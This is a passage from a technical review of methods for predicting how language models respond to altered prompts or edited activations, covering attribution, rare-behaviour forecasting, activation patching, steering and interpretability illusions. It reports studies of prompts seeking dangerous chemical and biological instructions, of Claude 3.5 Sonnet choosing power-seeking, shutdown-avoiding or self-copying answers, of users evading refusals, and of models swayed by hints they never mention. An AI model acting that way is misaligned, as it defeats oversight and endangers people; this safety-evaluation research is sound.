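SPEX assumes that nearly all these coefficients are close to zero. It chooses its deletions using an error-correcting code, which is normally used to recover messages sent over a noisy channel. It can then identify the sets with large coefficients from the pattern of outputs, without testing every set. It works on texts of up to about 1,000 words.

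Kang and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. They tested 10,000 new random deletions for each text, using texts from film reviews and two question-answering datasets. On long texts, SPEX predicted the outputs up to 20% more accurately than additive methods.

To reach this accuracy, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs when finding interactions of up to five words in a 100-word text. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number about tenfold. It builds on the observation that when several words matter jointly, smaller sets of the same words usually matter too. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, learn this kind of pattern well. ProxySPEX fits such trees to the model's outputs on texts with words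 randomly deleted, then extracts the most important interactions from the trees.

Across four datasets, including one that pairs images with captions, ProxySPEX was about 15–25% more accurate than LASSO. ProxySPEX kept improving as the researchers tested more deletions, while LASSO stopped. This suggests that LASSO's additive form, not a shortage of data, was limiting its accuracy, as in the Tuesday example. ProxySPEX does less well when words matter only in combination, because smaller sets of those words then have no effect that the trees can build on.

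It also still needs many more runs than the version of ContextCite that needs the fewest. Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n deletions for a text of n parts, or about 1,300–5,300 for 100 sentences. Both teams measured R² on random deletions, so their scores are weak evidence of how accurately the surrogates predict the effect of a single small edit.

### Rewording instead of deleting

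A surrogate fitted to deletions can't predict the effect of new wording. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a variant of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. In their SPEX analysis, "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley" jointly pushed the model towards this wrong answer, and Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the familiar version of the puzzle. If so, replacing "trolley" with "goods wagon" might correct the answer, but finding out would require running the new prompt.

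PromptEval, which Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues present in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), estimates a model's accuracy under many wordings, or templates, of the same set of questions. It borrows a model from educational testing, in which a pupil's chance of answering correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the template takes the place of the pupil:

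P(correct answer to question j with template i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ measures how well the template works and βⱼ how hard the question is. The researchers run a small, balanced sample of template–question pairs, fit the parameters, and use them to fill in the missing results. Features of a template's text, such as its punctuation or a numerical representation of its meaning, can help to estimate θᵢ.

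On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, PromptEval accurately estimated how performance varied across 100 templates with only as many runs as testing two in full would take. As few as 200 runs, or two per template, were often enough to estimate the median accuracy, but estimating the accuracy of the best and worst templates took more. PromptEval used some results from every template in a fixed pool, so this doesn't show how well it would predict an untested one.

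The formula is also additive, so it assumes that a template that helps with one question helps with all of them by the same amount in log-odds. Errors in this assumption may largely cancel out in an average over many questions, but an evaluator can't rely on that when predicting whether a new wording would change the answer to one particular question.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

All these methods work poorly when the behaviour is so rare that the record contains no examples. Importance sampling can help if researchers sample from a distribution that produces the behaviour more often, then reweight the results to match the original distribution. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), estimates of harmful output from 1,000 weighted samples agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples for most queries in a benchmark of harmful requests. The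 ordinary samples can't confirm rates far below 1 in 10,000, because they would usually contain no harmful responses. Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), apply importance sampling to the inputs, sampling those most likely to trigger the rare output.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of predicting how a model will behave on far more prompts than a developer can test. The developer may have tested perhaps 1,000 prompts, and some that users send may be much more likely to produce an unwanted behaviour than any of these. The method starts from how often each tested prompt produces the behaviour. When the behaviour is a specified piece of text, the model's probabilities give this rate directly, even if it is one in a million.

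1. Convert each rate p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. To forecast the highest rate among n prompts, find the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n and convert it back to a rate.

The straight line implies that −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts rises tenfold. For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a rate above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its previous value. Continuing the line gives a rate of about 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

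The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the tested prompts. Extreme-value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three types of distribution. The straight line is right for one of these, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues justify this choice mainly by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error falls regularly as more computing power is used in training. The analogy gives some reason to try the method but doesn't establish that the tail has this shape. If no prompt could push the rate above some ceiling, the line would eventually forecast rates that are too high, and ten points are too few to reveal this reliably.

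The main test used prompts designed to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100–1,000 prompts to forecast results for much larger sets, and compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of 10.

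| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest rate among 10,000–90,000 prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts with a rate above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response (forecast from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of about 50, although the absolute errors were small because the rates were tiny. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts of the highest rate were within a factor of 10. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the rate in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This matters because underestimates can give a developer false confidence.

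A second experiment comes closer to predicting how a model would behave under a different prompt. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in various fields and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, and copying itself elsewhere. They forecast the highest probability with which the model would choose the misaligned answer under any system prompt. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no tested prompt had raised the probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

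These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Users who adapt their prompts to get around a model's refusals would violate that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test such a shift. The method also does not identify which prompt will be the worst or give a rate for any particular altered prompt. Estimating the rate for a specific x* would require a method that uses its text, such as a forecaster trained on the model's responses to many other prompts.

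## Editing activations to imitate a different prompt

A prompt influences a response only through the model's activations, so researchers who have the weights can edit the activations to imitate a different prompt. The best-known method, activation patching, copies in an activation from a run on another prompt. It doesn't save a run, since the other prompt must still be run, but it can show which parts of the model carry the effect of a prompt change. Other methods construct the new activation instead of copying it, so researchers can try to imitate a condition that no prompt reliably creates.

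### Copying activations between runs

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2 by patching activations between prompts such as "The nurse said that" and an altered prompt, "The man said that".

1. Run the altered prompt and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt as far as a chosen layer.
3. At the position of "nurse", replace that layer's activation with the one saved at the position of "man".
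4. Continue the run, so that the model computes everything afterwards from the patched activation.
5. Compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" with those from the two unpatched runs.

The patched part can be the whole activation at one layer and position, or a single number in it, called a neuron. It can also be the output of an attention head, a component that passes information from earlier tokens to later ones.

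If researchers copy everything that the later computation uses, the output is exactly what the altered prompt would have produced. To predict a single token in a standard model, they only need to copy one layer's activations at every position, because the layers above have no other input. For a longer response, they have to copy the altered prompt's activations at every layer, because each new token also passes through the lower layers, where it would otherwise use activations from the original prompt. Vig and colleagues' prompts differed in only one word, so the change could affect the rest of the computation only through the activations at that word, and patching all the neurons there had exactly the same effect as changing the word.

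Copying only some of the activations shows what the model would output if that part of it responded to the altered prompt while everything else responded to the original, rather than what it would output under the altered prompt alone. There may be no single prompt that would produce the same combination of activations.

### Direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues took their measures from mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. In their example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug has an indirect effect on health through the aspirin and a direct effect by other routes. In a language model, the prompt change corresponds to the drug and the patched part to the aspirin.

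Let Y(a, b) be the probability of some output when the model runs on prompt a but the chosen part has the activation it would have on prompt b. Then

total effect = Y(x*, x*) − Y(x, x)

indirect effect = Y(x, x*) − Y(x, x)

direct effect = Y(x*, x) − Y(x, x).

Suppose the output is "yes" and the four runs give these probabilities.

| Prompt | Source of the part's activation | Probability of "yes" |
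|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.20 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.80 |
| Original | Altered | 0.55 |
| Altered | Original | 0.30 |

The total effect is 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.35 and the direct effect is 0.10. The last two add up to 0.45, and the remaining 0.15 comes from an interaction, because the part has more influence when the rest of the model is also processing the altered prompt.

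Because of the interaction, the share of the effect that passes through this part depends on which run is patched. Putting the part's altered activation into the original run raises the probability by 0.35, or 58% of the total effect. Putting its original activation back into the altered run lowers the probability by 0.50, or 83% of the total. Anyone who reports a single percentage should therefore say which run they patched. Measuring the effects in log-odds would not remove the discrepancy here, since the interaction would still make up 23% of the total.

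Vig and colleagues measured the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she", and defined each effect as the proportional change in this ratio. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1, so the total effect was about 93. Not all of this is bias, because the edit also replaces an occupation with an explicitly male word. Even a model that gave "he" and "she" equal probability after the nurse prompt would show an effect of about 12 if its ratio after the "man" prompt were also 13.1.

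Interactions between neurons were very large. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, the indirect effects of patching each neuron separately added up to 4.0, while patching them all together had an effect of 112.3. Patching a selected 4% of the neurons was enough to match the full effect, and many of the other neurons reduced the effect when added to the patch. By contrast, the separate effects of attention heads, measured on another set of sentences, added up to within about 11% of their joint effect, and patching 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them.

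The same problem affects the search for circuits, which are sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that tests a proposed circuit by patching in activations from a second prompt everywhere outside it. If the circuit is right, the model's preference between the two prompts' answers should hardly change. One of the benchmark's scores measures how far circuits of various sizes depart from the full model. A perfect score is 0, and randomly chosen circuits score about 0.7.

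Measuring the effect of every connection exactly takes a separate patched run for each one. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each activation. The exact method isn't always better. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", with lower scores being better. The exact method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5 0.5B, where a gradient method that averages over several steps scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They had to run the exact method on fewer examples because it was slow, and the effect of patching one connection may not predict the effect of patching many together.

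*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. Combining scores from several existing methods worked well, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect was positive in some samples of the data and negative in others. No method was best on both of the benchmark's measures.

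### Information that a model may not use

A probe can accurately read information that the model doesn't use. Vig and colleagues warn that the probe may even have learned to work out a property that the model never computed. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words. It removed a property, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT's activations and measured how much the predictions changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the predictions. Removal tests whether the model relies on a property, but doesn't show what the model would have output if the property had been different.

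Later methods changed the property to another value instead. AlterRep (2021) uses linear classifiers to find the directions that distinguish two values of a property, such as whether a word is inside a relative clause, and pushes the activation towards the opposite value. *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021) constructs "counterfactual embeddings" by working backwards through a probe. In one of its sentences, "The woman saw the boy and the dog [MASK] falling", the missing word could be "was", if only the dog is falling, or "were", if the boy and the dog both are.

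They start with a probe trained to predict a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's activations. They choose one of the two readings and, keeping the probe fixed, repeatedly adjust the activations to bring the probe's prediction closer to that reading. They then pass the adjusted activations through the remaining layers. If the model uses the same information as the probe, choosing the second reading should make "were" more likely.

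Tucker and colleagues found evidence that ordinary BERT uses grammatical structure in this way, but that a version trained to answer questions does not. Their probes had read structure accurately from both models, so accurate decoding does not guarantee that a model uses the information. The negative result is not conclusive, because the model might use another copy of the information that the probe did not read. A positive result can also mislead, because the adjustments might produce a divergent activation, unlike any the model produces on ordinary inputs, and that alone might change the output.

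### Swapping one variable

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed interchange interventions, which use patching to test a hypothesis about the steps a model follows. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding 17 and 25. If the model computes a carry variable, its value is 1 here, because 7 + 5 is more than 9, and 0 for 30 + 47. Copying only the representation of the carry from the second run into the first should then change the output from 42 to 32. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the model's output matches the output expected under the hypothesis.

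The answer 32 would be wrong for either prompt. The intervention shows what the model would output if one internal variable had a different value, which may not correspond to any change in the prompt. This could help an evaluator worried about compound edits. If the evaluator could find the part of an activation that represents a patient's gender and nothing else, they could change it to measure the effect of gender without editing the prompt.

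A variable is rarely confined to a few neurons. Geiger and colleagues also developed distributed alignment search, which searches for a variable along directions that can combine many neurons.

1. Choose a layer, a token position and a few random directions at right angles to one another.
2. Run two prompts, and call their activations at that position h and h*.
3. Replace the components of h along the chosen directions with those of h*. If the rows of a matrix R are these directions, each of length 1, the new activation is h′ = h + RᵀR(h* − h).
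4. Continue the first run with h′ and compare its output with the one the hypothesis predicts.
5. Adjust the directions to make the two agree more often, leaving the model unchanged, and repeat over many pairs.
6. Measure the accuracy on new pairs.

If the directions span the whole space, h′ equals h* and the procedure becomes an ordinary patch of the full activation. With fewer directions, h′ matches h* along those directions and h along all the others.

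The table gives the accuracy of four approaches on Llama-3.1 8B, each at its best layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. The last column gives the accuracy of the better of two entries in the BlackboxNLP competition, both of which extend distributed alignment search with non-linear functions.

| Variable | Full activation | Sparse autoencoder features | Distributed alignment search | BlackboxNLP 2025 |
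|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question | 68% | 65% | 91% | 94% |
| A city's continent | 62% | 72% | 83% | 89% |
| A city's country | 53% | 57% | 64% | 79% |
| A city's language | 57% | 57% | 70% | 79% |
| The carry in two-digit addition | 45% | 55% | 65% | 65% |

The three city variables are the closest to what an evaluator needs to isolate a patient's gender. The test changes one attribute, such as the country, and checks that the others stay the same. Half of the prompts ask about an attribute that should not change, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 50%. Patching the full activation scores little better than that for the country, because it changes every attribute at once. Even a score of 79% means errors on about one prompt in five, which could be larger than the bias an evaluator is trying to measure.

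Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama. The model may add without one, or represent it in a form these methods can't find. A more flexible method might find it, but Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough function can find almost any variable, including one the model does not have. Even ordinary distributed alignment search is trained to produce the expected outputs. High accuracy on new pairs shows that changing the directions it finds controls the output as predicted, but is weaker evidence that the model normally computes its answers this way.

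The benchmark also keeps only prompt pairs where the model answers both correctly, so an evaluator can't assume that the same variables explain the model's mistakes.

### Steering with a fixed vector

Steering adds the same vector to a model's activations on every prompt:

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the vector and α sets its strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on prompts that have some property minus the average on prompts that don't. Once researchers have v, they can apply it to a new prompt without writing or running an altered version.

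If steering along the direction v changes the model's behaviour, then v can influence the output, but the altered prompt might not have the same effect, partly because the researcher chooses α. Doubling α might double the rate of a behaviour even if the altered prompt would hardly change it. An evaluator who can run some altered prompts could choose the α that best reproduces their effects, then use it on other prompts.

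Adding a fixed vector to the activations can miss differences in how altering each prompt affects the output. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 50% probability to every original prompt, and altering the prompt raises the log-odds of "yes" by 2 for half of the prompts and has no effect on the rest. The true probabilities after the change are then 88% and 50%, which average 69%. A vector added at the last layer shifts the log-odds by the same amount on every prompt. If the vector is scaled to give the average shift of 1, the predicted probability is 73% for every prompt. This is close to the true average, but 15 points too low for half of the prompts and 23 points too high for the others.

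Ravfogel and colleagues replayed the sampler's noise and found that steering can also change text unrelated to the intended property. Choosing v from the features of a sparse autoencoder may not make steering more precise. Mueller and colleagues point out that such features have performed poorly against simple steering methods on AxBench, a steering benchmark. This agrees with their own finding that swapping these features isolates variables no better than swapping individual neurons.

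### Training an edit to reproduce the altered outputs

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* replaces the fixed vector with a trained edit that depends on the activation it changes. The researchers used Scruples, a dataset of personal stories with readers' judgements of whether each story's author was in the wrong. They asked two models, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, to make the same judgement. The altered prompt added the sentence "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think."

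This suggestion lowered Gemma's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and DeepSeek's from 72.3% to 62.5%. Among 500 responses from each model, a keyword search followed by manual checks found 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek that mentioned the suggestion, though the search may have missed some.

Responses to the two prompts soon diverge, which makes it hard to compare the activations behind them. The researchers therefore feed the model the same recorded response after each prompt and save the next-token distribution at every position. Since the response up to each position is the same in both runs, any difference between the distributions comes from the suggestion.

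1. Generate one response to each prompt, then run both responses under both prompts.
2. Take one prompt as the source and the other as the target. The method trains in both directions, to imitate adding the suggestion and removing it.
3. After the middle layer of the source run, use a small neural network F to compute an edit from the activation hⱼ at each position j and add it: h′ⱼ = hⱼ + F(hⱼ).
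4. Continue the run and compute the KL divergence between the target's next-token distributions and the edited ones, averaged over the response. To save computation, the comparison covers only the most probable tokens under either prompt and the token actually recorded.
5. Adjust F to reduce this divergence, leaving the model itself unchanged.

The researchers score the result by its recovery,

recovery = 1 − (KL divergence with the edit) / (KL divergence without it).

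A recovery of 100% would mean that the edit reproduced the target distributions exactly, and a negative value means that the edit moved the outputs further from the target.

On DeepSeek, the edit trained on outputs achieved a recovery of 47.8%, while the edit trained to match the target's activations at the middle layer achieved only 20.4%. On Gemma, training on activations could produce a negative recovery. In both models, the edit trained on activations matched the activations more closely than the edit trained on outputs, but was worse at reproducing the outputs.

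One likely reason is that matching activations treats errors in all directions as equally serious, although some directions affect the output much more than others. The suggestion's tokens also appear in only one of the prompts, so even a perfect match at the shared positions would not copy everything that the later layers use.

The comparison may exaggerate the advantage of training on outputs, because the two versions were allowed to edit different positions. The version trained on activations edited only the question and the response. The version trained on outputs could also edit the story, which has the same activations under both prompts because it comes before the suggestion. Any edit to the story's activations creates a state that neither prompt would produce, even if it improves the outputs.

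A recovery percentage also tends to be larger than the fraction of the way the probabilities moved toward their targets, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small difference. If an edit moves a token's probability from 40% to 50% when the target is 60%, the recovery is 75% even though the probability moved only half of the way. If every probability had moved the same fraction of the way, a recovery of 47.8% would correspond to a little over a quarter of the distance, and 20.4% to about a tenth. Running the altered prompt, where possible, would reveal much more about its output.

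The edit is more useful for finding where the suggestion has its effect. The researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much the edit at each token contributed to the recovery. This method adds up the output's sensitivity to each edit as the edits grow from zero to full strength. To check the estimates, they removed edits one at a time and reran the later layers, testing the five edits with the largest estimates and five random ones in each response. The median rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The correlation was lower in a small sample that included every token, most of which had very little estimated effect.

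Many of the highest estimates were for words in the question and for filler tokens, such as spaces, line breaks and punctuation. In Gemma, 29.5% of four-space indents were in the top 5% of tokens by estimated effect, about six times the share expected by chance. The evidence for filler tokens is weaker in DeepSeek. Full stops and commas appeared in its top 5% more often than most tokens, but only because they are common. 5.3% of full stops and 4.3% of commas reached the top 5%, about what chance would produce. The shares were much higher for words such as "wrong" (34.1%) and "author" (22.8%).

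A trained edit might work in ways that the original model doesn't, so the researchers then removed it and used ordinary activation patching. They copied real activations from the run on one prompt into the run on the other, at the filler tokens, the question or both. In Gemma, patching only the filler tokens gave 11.4% recovery, and patching both gave 16.2%. In DeepSeek, patching only the question gave 11.3%, and patching both gave 19.3%. Recovery was 2.3 to 8.1 times as high as when they patched the same number of random tokens.

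This is good evidence that the suggestion influences the unmodified models partly through these positions. The question's role is unsurprising, because the question comes straight after the suggestion and its activations can carry information from the suggestion. The role of the filler tokens is more surprising, since a reader checking the written reasoning would ignore them. But more than four fifths of the divergence remained after patching both sets, so most of the suggestion's effect must also depend on other positions or on parts of the model that the patch did not change.

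The researchers also looked at which words became more or less likely. In one story, the author had complained about a flight delay in front of the flight attendants. When the researchers edited the activations at a single indent to imitate removing the suggestion, Gemma became more likely to write that the author was responding to the attendants' poor "behavior" instead of poor "service". Such examples suggest that a hint can change how a model describes a situation even if the model never mentions the hint. The examples come from one kind of suggestion on one dataset. The recovery figures also do not measure how often the final judgement would change, because the response was fixed throughout.

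## When the edited activation is one the model never produces

An edited activation can lead to the same output as the altered prompt even if it is unlike any activation that prompt would produce. Later layers then produce that output through computation that no real prompt triggers. An evaluator learns little from the edit about how the model would respond to the altered prompt, and the same edit may give the wrong output on another prompt. The risk is greatest when no prompt creates the condition of interest, because there is no real output to compare with the edited one.

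### Waking a dormant dimension

Suppose an activation has two dimensions, which the later layers add to get a score. The model answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. The first dimension varies from prompt to prompt. The second is dormant, meaning that it stays at 0 on every prompt but would affect the answer if it changed. The original prompt gives (−2, 0) and the altered prompt gives (2, 0).

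Suppose a researcher wrongly believes that the model stores its answer along the diagonal between the two dimensions, and patches only that direction. The two activations differ by (4, 0). The part of this difference along the diagonal is (2, 2), so the patched activation is (0, 2).

| Run | Used dimension | Dormant dimension | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Altered prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
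| Original, patched along the used dimension | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Original, patched along the diagonal | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Both patches reproduce the altered prompt's score exactly. But after the diagonal patch, the dimension the model normally uses favours neither answer, and the whole score comes from the dormant dimension. Distributed alignment search can't distinguish these cases because it chooses directions by the outputs that patching them produces.

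In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) construct a case where patching changes the output along a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their toy network turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second dimension plus the third, which equals x. The first dimension doesn't affect the output, and the second is 0 for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the diagonal of the first two dimensions, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and the output from 1 to 5. The output now matches an input of 5, although the third dimension, the only one the network normally uses, is still 1.

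### The illusion in GPT-2

Real models have many ignored directions. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains a block called an MLP, which expands its input to 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on the block's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the task where Mary and John go to the store and John gives something to Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to pick the other name. The layer 8 MLP lies between the two groups but had seemed to contribute very little. They still found a direction in this MLP's activations that appeared to carry the signal, using distributed alignment search.

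The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured as the difference between the two names' logits. At 100%, the preference disappears. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output.

| What the patch replaced | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
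| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches work about equally well, as expected if the direction carried the signal. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that later layers don't use, and patching the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. The MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because they expect to find such directions in every MLP between two communicating components. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so a strong effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

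The same thing happened when the researchers tested facts in GPT2-XL. Patching one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but not after they removed the ignored part of that direction. They argue that this explains why ROME, a method that edits a fact by changing a model's weights, can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Perhaps ROME too activates a dormant pathway.

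### A dispute about the test

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations also vary in ignored directions, so even a good direction will usually have an ignored part. In the toy network, the third dimension is clearly the right one to patch, but it partly overlaps with an ignored direction, because raising it by 2 while lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the overlap leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct dimension.

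This figure depends on not rescaling what remains to length 1. Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation does rescale it, and say that rescaling would make the problem worse. But in the toy network, the rescaled patch gives an output of exactly 5, so the good direction passes. The misleading diagonal also passes, because the toy network's output depends on only one direction, so this network can't show whether the test is sound.

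Wu and colleagues also object that the effect is small. The MLP patches in GPT-2 changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, while Wu and colleagues often see much higher rates in their own work, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. They conclude that the search failed to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three components with this much influence would reliably change the answer. The objection is also weaker against the experiment on facts, where the patches did change answers.

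Wu and colleagues are right that the effects are real and reveal something about the network. But to imitate a prompt, an edit must also produce a state similar to the one the prompt would produce. On ordinary prompts, the MLP's output only weakly reflected the order of the names. After the patch, it reflected the order strongly and in the opposite direction, so the patch did not imitate an ordinary prompt.

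### How far common edits stray

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason why it is hard to avoid producing unnatural activations. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper proves that if natural activations fill a convex region (one without dents or holes), some patch of this kind will produce an activation outside it, unless the region is a box aligned with the axes.

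They then measured divergence in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested three methods of editing activations: adding the average difference between two conditions, distributed alignment search, and rebuilding activations from the features of a sparse autoencoder. For each, they measured the earth mover's distance between edited and natural activations, which is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between sets of natural activations.

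Not every such edit is misleading. If later layers don't use the part of the activation that changed, the edit can't affect the output. A change can also be harmless if, for example, later layers use only the sign of a number and the edit moves it from 3 to 1. The edited activation may contain a combination of values that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same.

Grant and colleagues give an example of a harmful edit in a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Adding the average difference vector between the classes to one of the B activations changes the answer to A, but only by switching on a unit that is off for all natural inputs of either class. When they added a context signal to the network, the same edited activation could also produce a third answer, C, in contexts where no natural activation would. An evaluator who tested the edit only in other contexts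 would have missed this. Whether such an edit is harmful depends on the claim it is used to support. It shows that adding the vector can change the answer, but not that the model normally decides this way.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the training of distributed alignment search. For example, if the edit should produce an activation that represents a French-speaking city in Africa, they average natural activations for such cities and penalise differences in direction or distance between the edited activation and this average. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy remained above 99%.

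In that task, alignments with less divergence also transferred better to classes left out of training. Divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on those classes. This is encouraging, but the network was small and the data artificial. The penalty also reduces harmless as well as harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway.

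### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful edits work for the wrong reason, so a detector of such edits can't be scored. Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) solved this by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway unit switches on only above a threshold, set just above the highest value reached on their benchmark prompts. The models' answers to those prompts therefore stayed the same, but an edit could still activate the pathway.

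Across their experiments, Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million edits meant to change whether a model chose "is" or "are", or "he" or "she". For every edit, they compared the output with the pathways on and off. If the edit gave the intended answer only when the pathways were on, it was a wrong-mechanism success.

Some detectors measure how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. Liu and Chen's method instead examines later layers. It reruns the edit while clamping neurons, forcing each one to stay within the range it had on natural prompts with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears.

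The table gives the range of average scores across models and tasks. A score is the chance that the detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Some pathways pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. Others kept every neuron within its range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

| Detector | Unusual individual neurons | Unusual combinations only |
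|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Distance from the local pattern of natural activations | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for natural variation in each direction | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' algorithm, which adds the unnatural part of the edit to other prompts | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Unusual activity in later layers | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
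| Clamping only rarely active neurons | 0.51–1.00 | 0.48–0.58 |
| Clamping all neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after fitting activity to the overall natural pattern | 0.82–1.00 | 0.55–0.92 |
| Clamping after fitting activity to the local natural pattern | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The two simplest distances often score below 0.5, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a hidden pathway lets a small edit change the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger edit. This result may partly reflect their design, since they calibrated the planted units to have large effects, and naturally occurring pathways might be weaker.

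Clamping also scores high partly because of how Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success. When the planted units are new and silent, clamping switches them off, which is almost the definition itself. The unusual combinations are a fairer test, and no detector passes it reliably. On the "he" or "she" task in Qwen2.5-7B, no detector did clearly better than guessing.

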